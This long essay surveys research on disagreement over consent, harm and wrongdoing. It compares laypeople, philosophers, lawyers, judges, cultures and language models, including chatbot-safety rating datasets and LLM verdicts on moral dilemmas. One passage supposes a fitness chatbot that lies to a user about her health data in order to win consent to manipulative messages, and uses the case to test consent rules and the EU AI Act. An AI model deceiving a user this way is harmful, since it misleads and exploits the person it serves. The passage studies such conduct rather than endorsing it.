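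The models differed from people more in their average ratings than in how they ranked the lies. People's average for the lie about the trip was somewhat above the midpoint, so they leaned toward saying that Steve had consented, while the models' average was far below it. The models' average ratings of the two lies also differed by only 0.35 points, a third of the human difference. These models might therefore correctly predict which of two lies people consider worse for consent, but they would wrongly predict whether the public thinks Steve consented. Arbel speculates that safety training makes models cautious about consent, though his experiment couldn't test this.

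### A fee in the fine print

Arbel's third replication looked at the levels directly, because the original study, by Meirav Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, had surveyed both laypeople and people with legal training. In that study, a company tells a consumer there is no fee, but the fine print allows it to charge $2.99 for each payment it processes. Participants rated how far the consumer had consented to the fee, how fair the fee was, and how likely a court was to enforce it.

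Laypeople and legally trained participants both rated enforcement highest, consent second and fairness lowest. But laypeople saw more consent than the legally trained participants and were more confident that a court would enforce the fee. All eight of Arbel's models gave the same ordering. Because the two groups share that ordering, it can't show whether the models reason like laypeople or like lawyers.

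Arbel therefore measured how close each model's three average ratings were to those of each group. With personas, five models were closer to laypeople, and the other three (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Medium) were closer to the legally trained group. Eight coin tosses would give at least five heads 36% of the time, so this is no real evidence that models in general are closer to laypeople. On average, the models matched laypeople on enforcement, fell about midway between the two groups on consent, and rated the fee as less fair than laypeople did. Personas moved these averages about 0.3 points closer to laypeople on each question.

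### When a chatbot asks for consent

The lay view of consent could weaken rules against manipulation by AI. Suppose a rule lets a chatbot influence a user's habits "with her consent". A fitness chatbot asks a woman whether it may send her messages designed to make her exercise more. She says she will agree only if her health data stays on her phone. The chatbot assures her that it does, and she agrees, but the company sells the data. On Bromwich and Millum's view, she hasn't consented to the messages. A layperson might well say that she has, because she knew what the messages were for and the lie was about something else. If the messages were really designed to make her buy supplements, the lie would be about the influence itself, and her agreement would probably count for less.

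The results on impulsive decisions suggest that people will still regard her consent as valid if the chatbot doesn't lie but asks when she will tap "agree" without thinking. These predictions come from studies in which people dealt with other people. Participants might judge a chatbot more harshly, particularly if it had been built to find such moments, whereas Marvin's doctor did nothing to make him careless.

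The EU's AI Act prohibits purposefully manipulative or deceptive AI techniques that appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to decide differently, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban doesn't depend on consent. It is closer to the philosophers' view than to the lay one, because it considers whether the technique changed the decision, not whether the lie was about the essence of what someone agreed to. The lie about health data would probably meet that part of the test. It is less clear whether selling the data does her significant harm, and "significant harm" also has borderline cases.

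A rule that relies on consent can explicitly provide that deception voids consent. Sommers praises Iowa's false-imprisonment law for covering confinement by "force, threat, or deception". She warns against wording like Arizona's, which covers victims deceived about "the nature of the act", because many people would read that as excluding even a lie about HIV.

Explicit wording would also help the people a rule is meant to protect. One of her participants recalled a doctor lying to him about insurance coverage. He was angry and thought he might have grounds to sue, but still believed he had consented of his own free will. A regulator that waits for complaints about deceptive chatbots may not hear from users like him.

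## Disagreement over what counts as harm

The AI Act's ban on manipulation depends on "significant harm", and people can disagree about harm for at least three reasons. Two parents may disagree about the facts, such as whether violent video games will make their ten-year-old aggressive. They may agree that a coach's joke about the boy's ears upset him for an afternoon, but disagree about whether this was bad enough to count as harm. Or they may disagree about which kinds of thing count. Suppose a hospital porter photographs an unconscious patient for fun, deletes the picture and never tells anyone. She suffers nothing, so whether he harmed her depends on whether an indignity the victim never learns of is a harm. People can also disagree about whether offense counts as harm, and whether risks that never materialize do.

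Better evidence could settle the dispute over the games, so that dispute is about the facts rather than the word "harm". People disagree about the joke because "harm" is vague, and about the photograph because the word is ambiguous. Surveys and labeling projects usually record only the verdict, so the three kinds of disagreement look alike in the data.

### Concepts that spread

In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam argued that psychologists' concepts of harm, including abuse, bullying, trauma and prejudice, had widened over several decades. He called this "concept creep". A concept creeps vertically when people apply it to milder cases, and horizontally when they apply it to new kinds of case, as when "bullying" spread from the schoolyard to the office. One possible cause of vertical creep is that clear cases become rarer, as suggested by the experiments in which people called purple dots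 blue once blue dots became rare.

People living at the same time also differ in how broadly they use these concepts. Haslam and Melanie McGrath developed the Harm Concept Breadth Scale, which presents short, mostly marginal cases of bullying, prejudice, trauma and mental disorder. People who accept more of these cases as examples score higher. In this line of research, people with broader concepts tended to be more politically liberal. But the score doesn't show whether someone accepts milder cases or more kinds of case, and two people with the same score may disagree about many of the cases.

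### Harm in seemingly harmless wrongs

Some acts strike people as wrong even though nobody seems to get hurt. In 1993 Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias asked people about offensive acts in stories written to rule out any harm. Ward and King report in *Individual Differences in Reliance on Intuition Predict Harsher Moral Judgments* that only 44–45% of those surveyed condemned the acts.

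Moral foundations theory, which Haidt helped develop, attributes such condemnation to concerns other than harm, such as purity, loyalty and respect for authority. Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein think instead that people who call an act wrong see harm in it. In their theory, dyadic morality, people match an act to a template in which one person intentionally makes another suffer, and they imagine a victim if the story lacks one. Gray and his coauthors found support for this: people under time pressure were more likely to see victims in such acts.

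Critics object that words like "harmful" often already imply wrongdoing, so the fact that people call wrong acts harmful proves little. In *Which appraisals are foundational to moral judgment?*, Piazza, Sousa and colleagues (2018) therefore asked about pain and reduced wellbeing separately from injustice. They had 155 Americans describe a wrong they had recently witnessed or heard about. An increase of one standard deviation in perceived injustice was associated with an increase of 0.48 standard deviations in perceived wrongness, compared with 0.29 for harm. But the same objection applies to their measure of injustice, because "unjust" implies wrongdoing at least as clearly as "harmful" does.

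Few people have recently witnessed incest or flag-burning, so the researchers also presented ten acts to Americans and Greeks. In one, a woman cooks and eats her dog after it dies of natural causes. Perceived impurity and disrespect for authority now also helped to predict how wrong people judged the acts to be, which counts against the idea that only pain and suffering matter. Gray and Schein can reply that harm takes many forms and depends on the observer. But their theory becomes harder to refute as it admits more kinds of harm, and the dispute becomes partly about which kinds count.

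Ratings of mild cases also depended more on how the researchers asked the question. Participants in one American sample first said whether each act was wrong and rated how wrong it was only if they answered "yes", with "no" counting as 1 out of 7. Another sample rated how "morally wrong" each act was without first answering a yes-or-no question. The average rating for kicking a dog in the head was 6.47 with the yes-or-no question and 6.65 without it. For cutting off one's family for a year after an argument, the average was 2.50 with the question and 3.81 without it.

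Ward and King looked for individual differences that might explain why some people condemn ambiguously harmful acts and others don't. In five studies, participants who said they trust their gut feelings condemned such acts more strongly. In a study of 320 people, those who had to consider harm and victims before giving a moral verdict were more lenient than those who considered them afterwards. In another study, of 236 people, encouraging participants to deliberate also made them more lenient. In both of these studies, people who trust their intuition remained harsher than others.

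Participants judged these acts less harshly when they thought about the harm first, which would be unexpected if the harm were obvious. This doesn't refute dyadic morality, because some participants may have assumed there was a victim and changed their minds when they couldn't find one.

### A hundred raters for one conversation

AI companies run into these disagreements when they pay people to label text as harmful or safe. Most labeling projects collect three to five ratings per conversation, and developers commonly keep only the majority verdict. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 Americans of varied age and ethnicity rate each of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They dropped 19 raters for low-quality work, which left 104 ratings per conversation. A companion set has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings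 each, from raters in the United States and India.

The raters of the 350 conversations answered 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. A single "yes" made the overall rating "unsafe". Just over 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure". Two people who both rated a reply "unsafe" may have objected to different things, such as an insult and a false medical claim, so the overall ratings hide some disagreement about the kind of harm.

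*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. These groups are small, and the conversation probably isn't typical, because the researchers chose it to illustrate a division.

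A majority vote reduces these ratings to the single label "unsafe" and discards the other 43 ratings. Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn that the gray zone is similarly lost when language models force borderline cases into a crisp label. The label also depends on who votes. If 59% of all potential raters would call the reply unsafe, about a third of five-person panels would have no majority for "unsafe". If a large pool were three-quarters White and one-quarter Black, the rates above would give 44.5% "unsafe", which is short of a majority even though most Black raters objected to the reply.

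Company experts also rated the 350 conversations and disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. In 30% of the conversations, the expert said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe", and in 4% the reverse happened. The crowd wasn't necessarily mistaken, because the experts define the guidelines for raters and may have applied a definition of "unsafe" that ordinary people don't share.

### Choosing a jury

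Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, propose that developers explicitly choose whose verdicts a classifier should follow. They used 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people from a pool of 17,280. Their system learns to predict how each rater would rate a new comment, based on the comment's text and the rater's traits and other ratings. A moderator specifies the makeup of a twelve-person jury, for example six women and six men. The system picks raters who fit and averages their predicted ratings. It repeats this with many juries of the same makeup and returns the median of these averages.

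Given the rates from the lynching conversation, a jury of nine White and three Black members would lean against calling the reply unsafe, while a jury with six of each would narrowly favor calling it unsafe, at 53%.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 content moderators to design juries and could analyze 16 of the designs. The share of non-White members on these juries was 2.9 times that in the original pool, and the juries changed 14% of the classifications. This shows that the choice of jurors affects the classifications, but not that the new verdicts are better. Someone still has to decide who sits on the jury, and because the jury returns one verdict, its majority can outvote a minority just as the crowd's can. The system does display the predicted dissent, though, and it can find the smallest change in the jury's makeup that would reverse the verdict.

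### How much demographics explain

Filling jury seats by race or gender helps only to the extent that such traits predict verdicts. Gordon and colleagues measured how well they predict ratings on the 0-to-4 toxicity scale. A standard classifier, which makes one prediction for everybody, missed individual ratings by an average of 0.90 points. The error fell to 0.81 when the system was also given raters' traits, such as race, gender, age, education and politics, and to 0.61 when it could also learn from each person's other ratings. Group traits therefore accounted for about a third of the improvement.

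Homan and colleagues analyzed the DICES ratings with statistical models. A model that used only which person had rated which conversation accounted for 58.8% of the variation. Adding race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised this to 60.4%. The increase is small partly because the first model already included a personal tendency for each rater, which would reflect any effect of the rater's background. The added factors alone accounted for 28.1%, but the share due to demographics is probably well below that, because the figure includes the phase of data collection, which was associated with the largest differences.

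Differences in ratings were clearer for combinations of traits than for single traits. Neither race nor gender clearly predicted ratings when the researchers held the other traits constant. But compared with White raters, East Asian women rated fewer conversations unsafe, and South Asian women rated more unsafe.

### Models on everyday dilemmas

Researchers often use the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" to compare how models and people judge contested conduct. Users describe a conflict, and others say who was at fault. The verdicts concern blame rather than harm, though many of the disputes are about who hurt whom. *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) tested seven models on 10,826 posts. The Reddit verdict for each post is the one given in the highest-scoring comment. The paper measured agreement on a scale where 1 is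 perfect agreement, 0 is chance-level agreement, and negative values mean systematic disagreement.

| | Blames only the other party (%) | Blames only the poster (%) | Agreement with Reddit | Agreement with itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 76.4 | 17 | | |
| GPT-4 | 75 | 12.7 | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 88.1 | 7.3 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| Claude Haiku | 86.9 | 8.3 | 0.17 | 0.89 |
| GPT-3.5 | 55.3 | 31.3 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
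| Gemma 7B | 60.8 | 14.7 | −0.03 | 0.41 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1 | 79.2 | −0.29 | 0.37 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.6 | 6.2 | −0.52 | 0.71 |

GPT-4 blamed each side about as often as Reddit users did, but often in different posts. Each model generally agreed with itself more than with the others, so the differences between models aren't just random. Still, the more models blamed the poster, the larger the share of commenters who did so.

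In one post, a woman refused to go into a store to buy emergency contraception for her 18-year-old sister, who has social anxiety. The top commenter blamed the woman for risking her sister's future. Most of the models instead weighed the sister's need for support against her need to become independent, so they differed from the commenter over which possible harm mattered, not over how bad a given harm was. The seven models gave four different verdicts.

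The top comment doesn't show whether other commenters agreed with it, so Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared the percentage of people who called the conduct acceptable with the percentage of model answers that did. They used 1,618 rewritten posts with an average of 32 human verdicts each. When at least 90% of people agreed, the two percentages were close. When people were almost evenly split, the GPT models' percentages differed from the human ones by about 34 points on average, and those of a panel of different models by about 30. On these divided cases, even the best models often gave mostly one answer, usually "acceptable".

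The models also drew on a narrower range of values in their reasons. Their ten most common values made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

A model's own verdict is also least stable in divided cases. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 on 2,939 posts. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of the verdicts, about as many as asking again might. Retelling the same events from another point of view or in more neutral language altered 24.3%. Verdicts changed most often in cases where nobody was to blame.

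How the task was presented mattered even more. Only 35.7% of model-story pairs produced the same verdict under all three presentations. In one of the three, the model answered freely and another model sorted its answer into a category, so some of the mismatches may be sorting errors. The models tested are no longer current, and newer ones may be more consistent.

### Are the raters just careless?

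Hurried or careless work by paid raters probably doesn't explain much of the human disagreement. Aroyo and colleagues had already removed raters who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label, and the remaining 104 still disagreed widely. Carelessness is also a less plausible explanation when there are many raters. One slip can turn a 4–1 vote into a 3–2 vote, but it would take dozens to explain why 35 people called the reply about the lynching tree safe. Random slips would also be unlikely to differ so much between Black and White raters.

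Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work in which more than a third of raters, on average, disagreed with a "toxic" label even after the researchers accounted for labeling noise. They also cite a study of misinformation in which three professional fact-checkers all agreed on only half of the web pages they judged. Their own system predicted individual raters' scores for new comments fairly well, which suggests that people follow personal standards, although a careless rater who gave every comment the same score would also be easy to predict.

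Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need better ways to separate sincere differences from rater error and poorly designed tasks. Each person rated each of the 350 conversations only once, so the data can't show how many raters would have changed their answers a month later, as the Princeton students did about the parachute.

Raters might also disagree because a short text leaves out facts they need. The Reddit posts are some evidence against this, since they describe a conflict in detail and people still split almost evenly on some of the dilemmas Russo and colleagues collected. Commenters can also reply that they need more information, but this was the official verdict on only about 2% of the posts in Sachdeva and van Nuenen's data. However, a post gives only one side's account, so readers may still be assuming different facts.

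A better test would add details to the same case one at a time and ask the same people for a verdict after each one. If their disagreement is about the facts, their verdicts should converge as details are added. But no amount of detail about the porter and his photograph would settle whether an indignity that the patient never discovers is a harm.

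## Whether legal or philosophical training changes the verdict

Philosophers have argued that experiments on laypeople are weak evidence about experts. This argument, called the expertise defense, grants that untrained people's verdicts change with irrelevant details, such as the order of the questions, but holds that trained people's verdicts should be steadier. Rini, in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, cites the common analogy that nobody distrusts mathematicians because ordinary people have poor intuitions about infinite series. Similar reasoning would support siding with company experts when they and ordinary raters disagree about whether a chatbot's reply is safe.

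Felipe Jiménez makes a similar argument about law, putting legal officials and participants "in the driver's seat" for legal concepts (quoted in Martínez 2025, *Traditional and Computational Canons*). His claim goes further than the analogy with mathematicians, who are better at finding answers that don't depend on them. Judges partly make a concept like proximate cause by using it, so a layperson who uses the phrase differently may be talking about something else.

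Jiménez's argument doesn't cover every word in the law. When a court looks for a word's ordinary meaning, its standard is how the public uses the word, and Jiménez also makes an exception for "reasonable". The argument also assumes that judges' verdicts follow from a concept they share. A verdict that depends on whether the judge likes the defendant is poor evidence of what the concept covers.

Training can move the boundary of a concept, reduce disagreement among those who apply it, or remove the influence of something irrelevant, and it can do one of these without the others. Suppose researchers ask whether a guide dog's owner broke a dog ban, and describe him as likable to some participants and unpleasant to others. These invented figures are the percentages who say that he broke it:

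| | Likable owner | Unpleasant owner |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 40 | 60 |
| Graduates of school A | 80 | 100 |
| Graduates of school B | 50 | 50 |

School A taught its students to follow a rule's text. Its graduates find more violations than laypeople do and agree with each other more, but the owner's manners still change the result by 20 points. School B's training removed the effect of the owner's manners, but its graduates are as divided as they could be over whether the rule was violated.

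### Philosophers and the runaway boxcar

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested philosophers on two cases that many of them teach. In both, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In one, Vicki flips a switch that diverts the boxcar to a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In the other, Jane pushes a hiker wearing a heavy backpack in front of the boxcar, which kills him and saves the five.

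In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), some participants read the switch case first and others the push case. Schwitzgebel (2011) gives the percentages who rated the two acts as equally good or bad:

| | Switch first | Push first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53 | 68 |
| Academics in other fields | 55 | 71 |
| Philosophers | 54 | 73 |
| Philosophers with a PhD and competence in ethics | 50 | 75 |

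The order matters because opinions about the switch are less firm than opinions about the push. People who have just condemned the push tend to condemn the switch too, but people who have just accepted the switch often still condemn the push. Philosophers, including the 91 in the last row, were at least as susceptible to this order effect as everyone else.

The order also seemed to affect which principles philosophers endorsed. According to the doctrine of double effect, killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving others. Schwitzgebel (2015) reports that 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine if they had seen the switch case first, and 46% if they had seen the push case first. They may have chosen the principle that fitted the verdicts they had just given.

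A larger study in 2015, with 497 philosophers and 921 other academics, did not replicate that last result. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, report that 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after one order and 62% after the other. But the order still affected verdicts on the cases. Across both groups, 24% rated the push and the switch equally when the switch came first, and 45% did when it came second. On a seven-point scale of moral badness, the switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations. The average for the push changed only from 5.5 to 5.2.

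Half of the participants had to wait at least fifteen seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of the case. They took about twice as long as the rest, and fewer of them rated the two acts equally (39% versus 54%). So reflection changed their verdicts, but the researchers found no sign that it made the order matter less.

The order also mattered no less to philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about such cases. Among specialists in ethics, 26% rated the acts equally when the switch came first and 56% when it came second. Among the other philosophers, 42% and 52% did. These figures include a version with a trapdoor instead of a push. The difference between the groups could be due to chance.

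Wording affected philosophers too. They chose between a program that would save 200 of 800 people for certain and one with a one-in-four chance of saving everyone, or between similar options in a nuclear accident. 32% chose the risky option when the wording gave the number of people who would be saved, and 79% did when it gave the number who would die. Among other academics, the figures were 43% and 83%.

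Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood object that people may learn something from the first case, which would make it reasonable to judge the second differently. Schwitzgebel replies that specialists are unlikely to learn anything from a boxcar story in under a minute. Rini finds the results puzzling because someone who has taught a case for years should remember her answer, whatever order the questions come in. She suspects that the affected philosophers never had a settled opinion, which is harmless if they don't build theories on their reactions to such cases.

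On that interpretation, the effect may be limited to a minority of philosophers, since the rise from 54% to 73% requires only about a fifth of them to have answered differently. But a philosopher can't tell by introspection whether she belongs to that fifth, and those who claimed stable opinions were no less affected. Rini replies that professionals may be reluctant to call their own opinions unstable in a survey. That is plausible, but it also makes it hard to identify the experts the defense is meant to cover.

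Training may help with some effects. Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested moral philosophers and laypeople on five of them. In one case, Carl can divert a shark from five swimmers toward a fisherman. Laypeople's answers depended significantly on whether the question mentioned saving the swimmers or killing the fisherman, but the philosophers' didn't. Horvath and Wiegmann call this a genuine advantage. However, an effect can be significant in one group and not in another even if it is equally large in both. Across the five cases, the groups did not differ significantly.

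### Lawyers and the text of a rule

Lawyers do seem to differ from laypeople in what they count as breaking a rule. *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen et al., 2022) reports studies with 5,794 participants in total, including a survey in 15 countries. One rule used in the studies, described in Georgetown Law's *Do People Prefer the Text or the Spirit of the Law?* (2023), punishes any driver whose breath test detects alcohol and is meant to prevent accidents. A driver who has just used a mouthwash containing alcohol breaks the rule's text without defeating its purpose, while a driver who has taken ecstasy does the opposite.

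Participants mostly went by the text, but how much they relied on it varied markedly between countries, because moral opinions of the driver's act influenced verdicts more in some countries than in others. Legal experts relied on the text more than laypeople did and were more inclined to set their moral opinions aside.

Hannikainen and colleagues think this tendency can come from needing to agree with other people. In their experiment, two players who couldn't communicate had an incentive to give the same answer, and this made them follow the text more closely. Suppose 60% of people think the mouthwash driver did nothing wrong and 40% think he did. Two players who follow their consciences will give the same answer 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while two who follow the text will always agree.

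That advantage depends on the text being clear. The judges in Tobia's vehicle study split about evenly on whether a canoe is a vehicle, so two judges who both follow the text of a vehicle ban would still disagree on canoes about half the time. The game also doesn't show that lawyers became textualists because they needed to agree. Law schools may teach textualism directly, or people who like rules may be more likely to study law. The same doubt applies to every comparison between experts and laypeople, because people are not randomly assigned to law school.

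Legal training seems to matter less when the question is what a text means. Martínez gave 2,373 lawyers and 4,533 laypeople a set of 180 disputes in which a judge had called the meaning plain. Typically, 75–80% of each group agreed on one interpretation, and the two groups usually favored the same one. The lawyers had expected to differ from laypeople more than they did. But Martínez chose texts that a general reader could follow, and lawyers may differ more from laypeople on technical ones.

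In a study reported by PsyPost, legal professionals' verdicts matched the judicial philosophy they professed 54% of the time, compared with 38% for the public. Greater consistency won't necessarily make judges agree with each other more, because two judges with opposite philosophies will disagree more often if each applies her own faithfully.

### Judges, severe harm and sympathetic defendants

In a 2017 study, Markus Kneer and Sacha Bourgeois-Gironde gave professional judges in France cases like Knobe's story of the chairman who harms the environment as a side effect of a business decision. The judges were more willing to call a side effect intentional when it was bad, and the worse it was, the more willing they were.

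Someone who thinks moral evaluation is part of the ordinary concept of intention can defend laypeople who let the severity of a harm affect whether they call it intentional. This defense is harder to extend to the judges, because criminal law treats harm and intent as separate questions. If judges' usage settles what the legal concept is, as a follower of Jiménez could argue, then the severity of the harm is part of what lawyers mean by a guilty mind, which few lawyers would accept.

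Legal professionals seem to resist some other influences better. *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* compared 45 criminal judges, 60 criminal attorneys and 64 other people. All three groups overestimated the damage from intentional harm relative to accidental harm. But the judges and attorneys were less biased in their ratings of accidental harm, and gruesome descriptions influenced them less.

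In the best-known experiment with judges, Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real war crimes case from the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (Posner and Saran, 2025, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*). The materials portrayed the defendant either sympathetically or unsympathetically, and precedent favored either upholding or overturning his conviction. The defendant's character was legally irrelevant, but it had a large effect on the judges' decisions, while precedent had no detectable effect. In their written reasons, the judges discussed precedent and didn't mention his character. When Spamann and Klöhn gave the case to law students, precedent affected the students' decisions and sympathy did not.

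The study had only 31 judges, so about 15 saw each version of the defendant and about 15 saw each version of the precedent. In groups that small, a difference has to be at least roughly 35 percentage points to be unlikely to arise by chance. The effect of sympathy for the defendant was that large, but the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of precedent. The precedent was also weak enough that a judge may legitimately decline to follow it.

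Other experiments make the effect of sympathy more credible. In a 2015 study by Andrew Wistrich, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Chris Guthrie, judges were more likely to cancel a credit card debt from caring for a sick relative than one from a spring break trip.

The law students had legal training but had never been judges, so training alone can't explain why the judges responded to the defendant. Judges may learn with experience that they can usually find a legal argument for the result that seems fair. Students may treat the case as an exam that tests whether they noticed the precedent. Hannikainen's experts resembled the students more than the judges, perhaps because they only had to say whether someone had broken a rule, not what should happen to him.

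### Which group the models resemble

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the war crimes appeal to GPT-4o. Like the students, the model followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant was. The technology news site Tech.co reports that the model followed precedent over 90% of the time, compared with 85% for the students. Posner and Saran tried to prompt the model to behave more like a human judge, but did not succeed.

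In a lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said, "The AI was a formalist," meaning that it simply applied the law. He said the pattern held in further experiments. In one of them, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran gave the newer GPT-5 a case that Daniel Klerman and Spamann had used with federal judges. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so only about half the time.

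For that comparison, Posner and Saran counted any departure from the law as an error, following the original study. They acknowledge that some departures may not be lawless. A law such as "drive at a reasonable speed", unlike "drive at most 55", leaves the judge some discretion, and a judge who departs from the expected answer may be using it. A perfect score is therefore more impressive where the law is clear than in borderline cases, where it may only mean that the model chose the same answers as the researchers.

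GPT-4o's resemblance to law students also doesn't extend to every legal task. In Martínez's 180 disputes, models predicted the majority interpretation of laypeople better than that of lawyers. Among models from GPT-3.5 onward, newer and reasoning models did no better than older ones. But Martínez asked models to predict other people's answers, while Posner and Saran asked for a decision. A model could correctly predict that most laypeople would pity a defendant and still uphold his conviction.

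Such predictions could help to correct judges' false consensus bias. In about 70% of cases, the lawyers in Martínez's study overestimated how many of their peers would agree with them, while the model overestimated agreement in barely a third. But a judge who wants to know how other lawyers read a clause would do better to ask lawyers, who predicted each other's answers more accurately than the models did.

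## Differences between cultures and whose verdicts models match

Most of these comparisons between lawyers and laypeople took place within one country, where both groups share a legal system and usually a language. People from different countries may disagree more. The 15-country survey found that reliance on a rule's text varied by country. But psychologists have often assumed that some parts of moral judgment are the same everywhere, such as judging an accident less harshly than a deliberate act.

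### Accidents and excuses in ten societies

Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, tested this assumption with 322 people from ten societies. Eight were small traditional societies, including the Hadza, the Himba, the Tsimane and the people of Yasawa Island in Fiji. The other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a village in Ukraine. Participants heard stories in which someone hit a person, took another's bag, poisoned a village well or broke a food taboo. The versions differed in whether the person acted on purpose or by accident, or in whether they had a motive for the act or a reason not to do it. Participants rated how bad the act was, how much punishment it deserved and how it would affect the person's reputation.

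Overall, intent raised the odds of a harsher rating fivefold, so if half of the ratings of an accident reach a certain severity, 83% of the ratings of the intentional act do. The same calculation gives 95% for theft, 88% for poisoning and only 60% for the food taboo.

Intent mattered most in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and had no significant overall effect among the Himba or on Yasawa. The results for individual stories are less reliable. Only about 16 of the roughly 32 people in each society heard the intentional version of a given story, so the study could have missed moderate effects.

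A second study supports the result for Yasawa, where people have a norm against speculating about others' reasons. According to *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, indigenous Fijians there judged accidental harms more harshly than Indo-Fijians and North Americans did. Prompting people to focus on a character's thoughts influenced the indigenous Fijians more than the other two groups. They may be able to consider thoughts but usually don't.

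Barrett and his coauthors also asked about excuses for hitting someone. Virtually every society largely excused hitting in self-defense or to reach a bucket to put out a fire. None excused a man who hit a weak person because he believed that toughening people up was praiseworthy. In Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, people were much more lenient if the man was mentally ill or had mistaken a playful scuffle for a real fight. On Yasawa, neither made a difference. Societies may disagree more about the mistake because an onlooker can see an attacker or a fire but not a mistaken belief.

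### When a state of mind matters

*Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026), a review of this research, argues that people everywhere can consider what a wrongdoer intended and believed, and do so when it is worth the effort and social risk. Knowing who meant to harm them benefits people who can choose their friends and business partners more than people who depend on relatives they can't replace. But people who depend on such relatives may still care about motives. Turkana cattle raiders, for example, discuss whether an accused deserter acted from cowardice before they punish him.

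How much intentions matter also varies within a society. People rely on them more when judging whether an act was wrong than when choosing a punishment, and they judge accidents more harshly when another task distracts them. English courts convict drunk drivers without proof of a guilty mind. Many American and British jurisdictions used to excuse owners the first time their dog bit someone, but now hold them liable for the first bite too.

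The review's account fits many findings, but it is easy to think of a cost or benefit after seeing the results. A simpler generalization, that intent matters less for disgusting acts than for harmful ones, is already in doubt. Early studies found this difference, but Kupfer and colleagues report that it disappeared when researchers gave equally clear information about intent in both cases, even in Iran, where purity is an important moral value.

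### Laws that could not exist

People in different countries agree more about what can count as a law. In 1964 Fuller described eight procedural principles that he thought a legal system must respect. For instance, its laws must be public, general and understandable, and must not punish acts that were legal at the time.

*Are There Cross-Cultural Legal Principles?* (Hannikainen, Tobia and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 3,054 people about these principles in Brazil, Cambodia, Colombia, Germany, India, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. One group judged whether any actual laws violate each principle, and the other judged whether any laws *could*. On average, 54% of the first group said that actual laws respect the principles, while 81% of the second said that laws could not violate them. Together these answers are paradoxical, because retroactive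 laws, for example, must be possible if they exist.

In 84 of the 88 combinations of 11 countries and eight principles, people tended to say that laws could not violate the principle. The gap between the group asked whether laws must respect the principles and the group asked whether actual laws do was small in India and the United Kingdom, with odds ratios below 1.6, and large in Brazil and Poland, with ratios above 7.5. If half of a country's people say that actual laws respect a principle, a ratio of 1.6 means that 62% say laws must, and a ratio of 7.5 means that 88% say so. But the researchers recruited through online panels in India and the United Kingdom and by word of mouth in Brazil and Poland, so the difference may come from who took part.

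The agreement may also hold only for people's first reactions. In an earlier American study, people who saw both questions together showed the opposite pattern: they said that laws often respect the principles but could violate them. Seeing both versions also changed people's verdicts about moral luck.

### One comment, eight regions

For *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), 4,309 people in 21 countries rated how offensive social media comments were. The researchers grouped the countries into eight regions, such as Latin America, Western Europe and the "Sinosphere", which includes China and South Korea. At least three people from each region rated each of the 4,554 comments.

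On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, people's agreement with others in their own region ranged from 0.09 to 0.14, and their agreement with people elsewhere ranged from 0.09 to 0.11. The gap was widest in sub-Saharan Africa, where agreement within the region was 1.36 times as high as agreement with outsiders, while in the Sinosphere the two were equal. Regions therefore differ, but people within a region also disagree a great deal, as the American raters of chatbot conversations did. Agreement was low partly because the researchers picked many comments that had divided earlier raters.

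Grouping people by moral values instead of region produced the most cohesive group of all, with a ratio of 1.46, but also a group whose members agreed less with each other than with outsiders (0.75).

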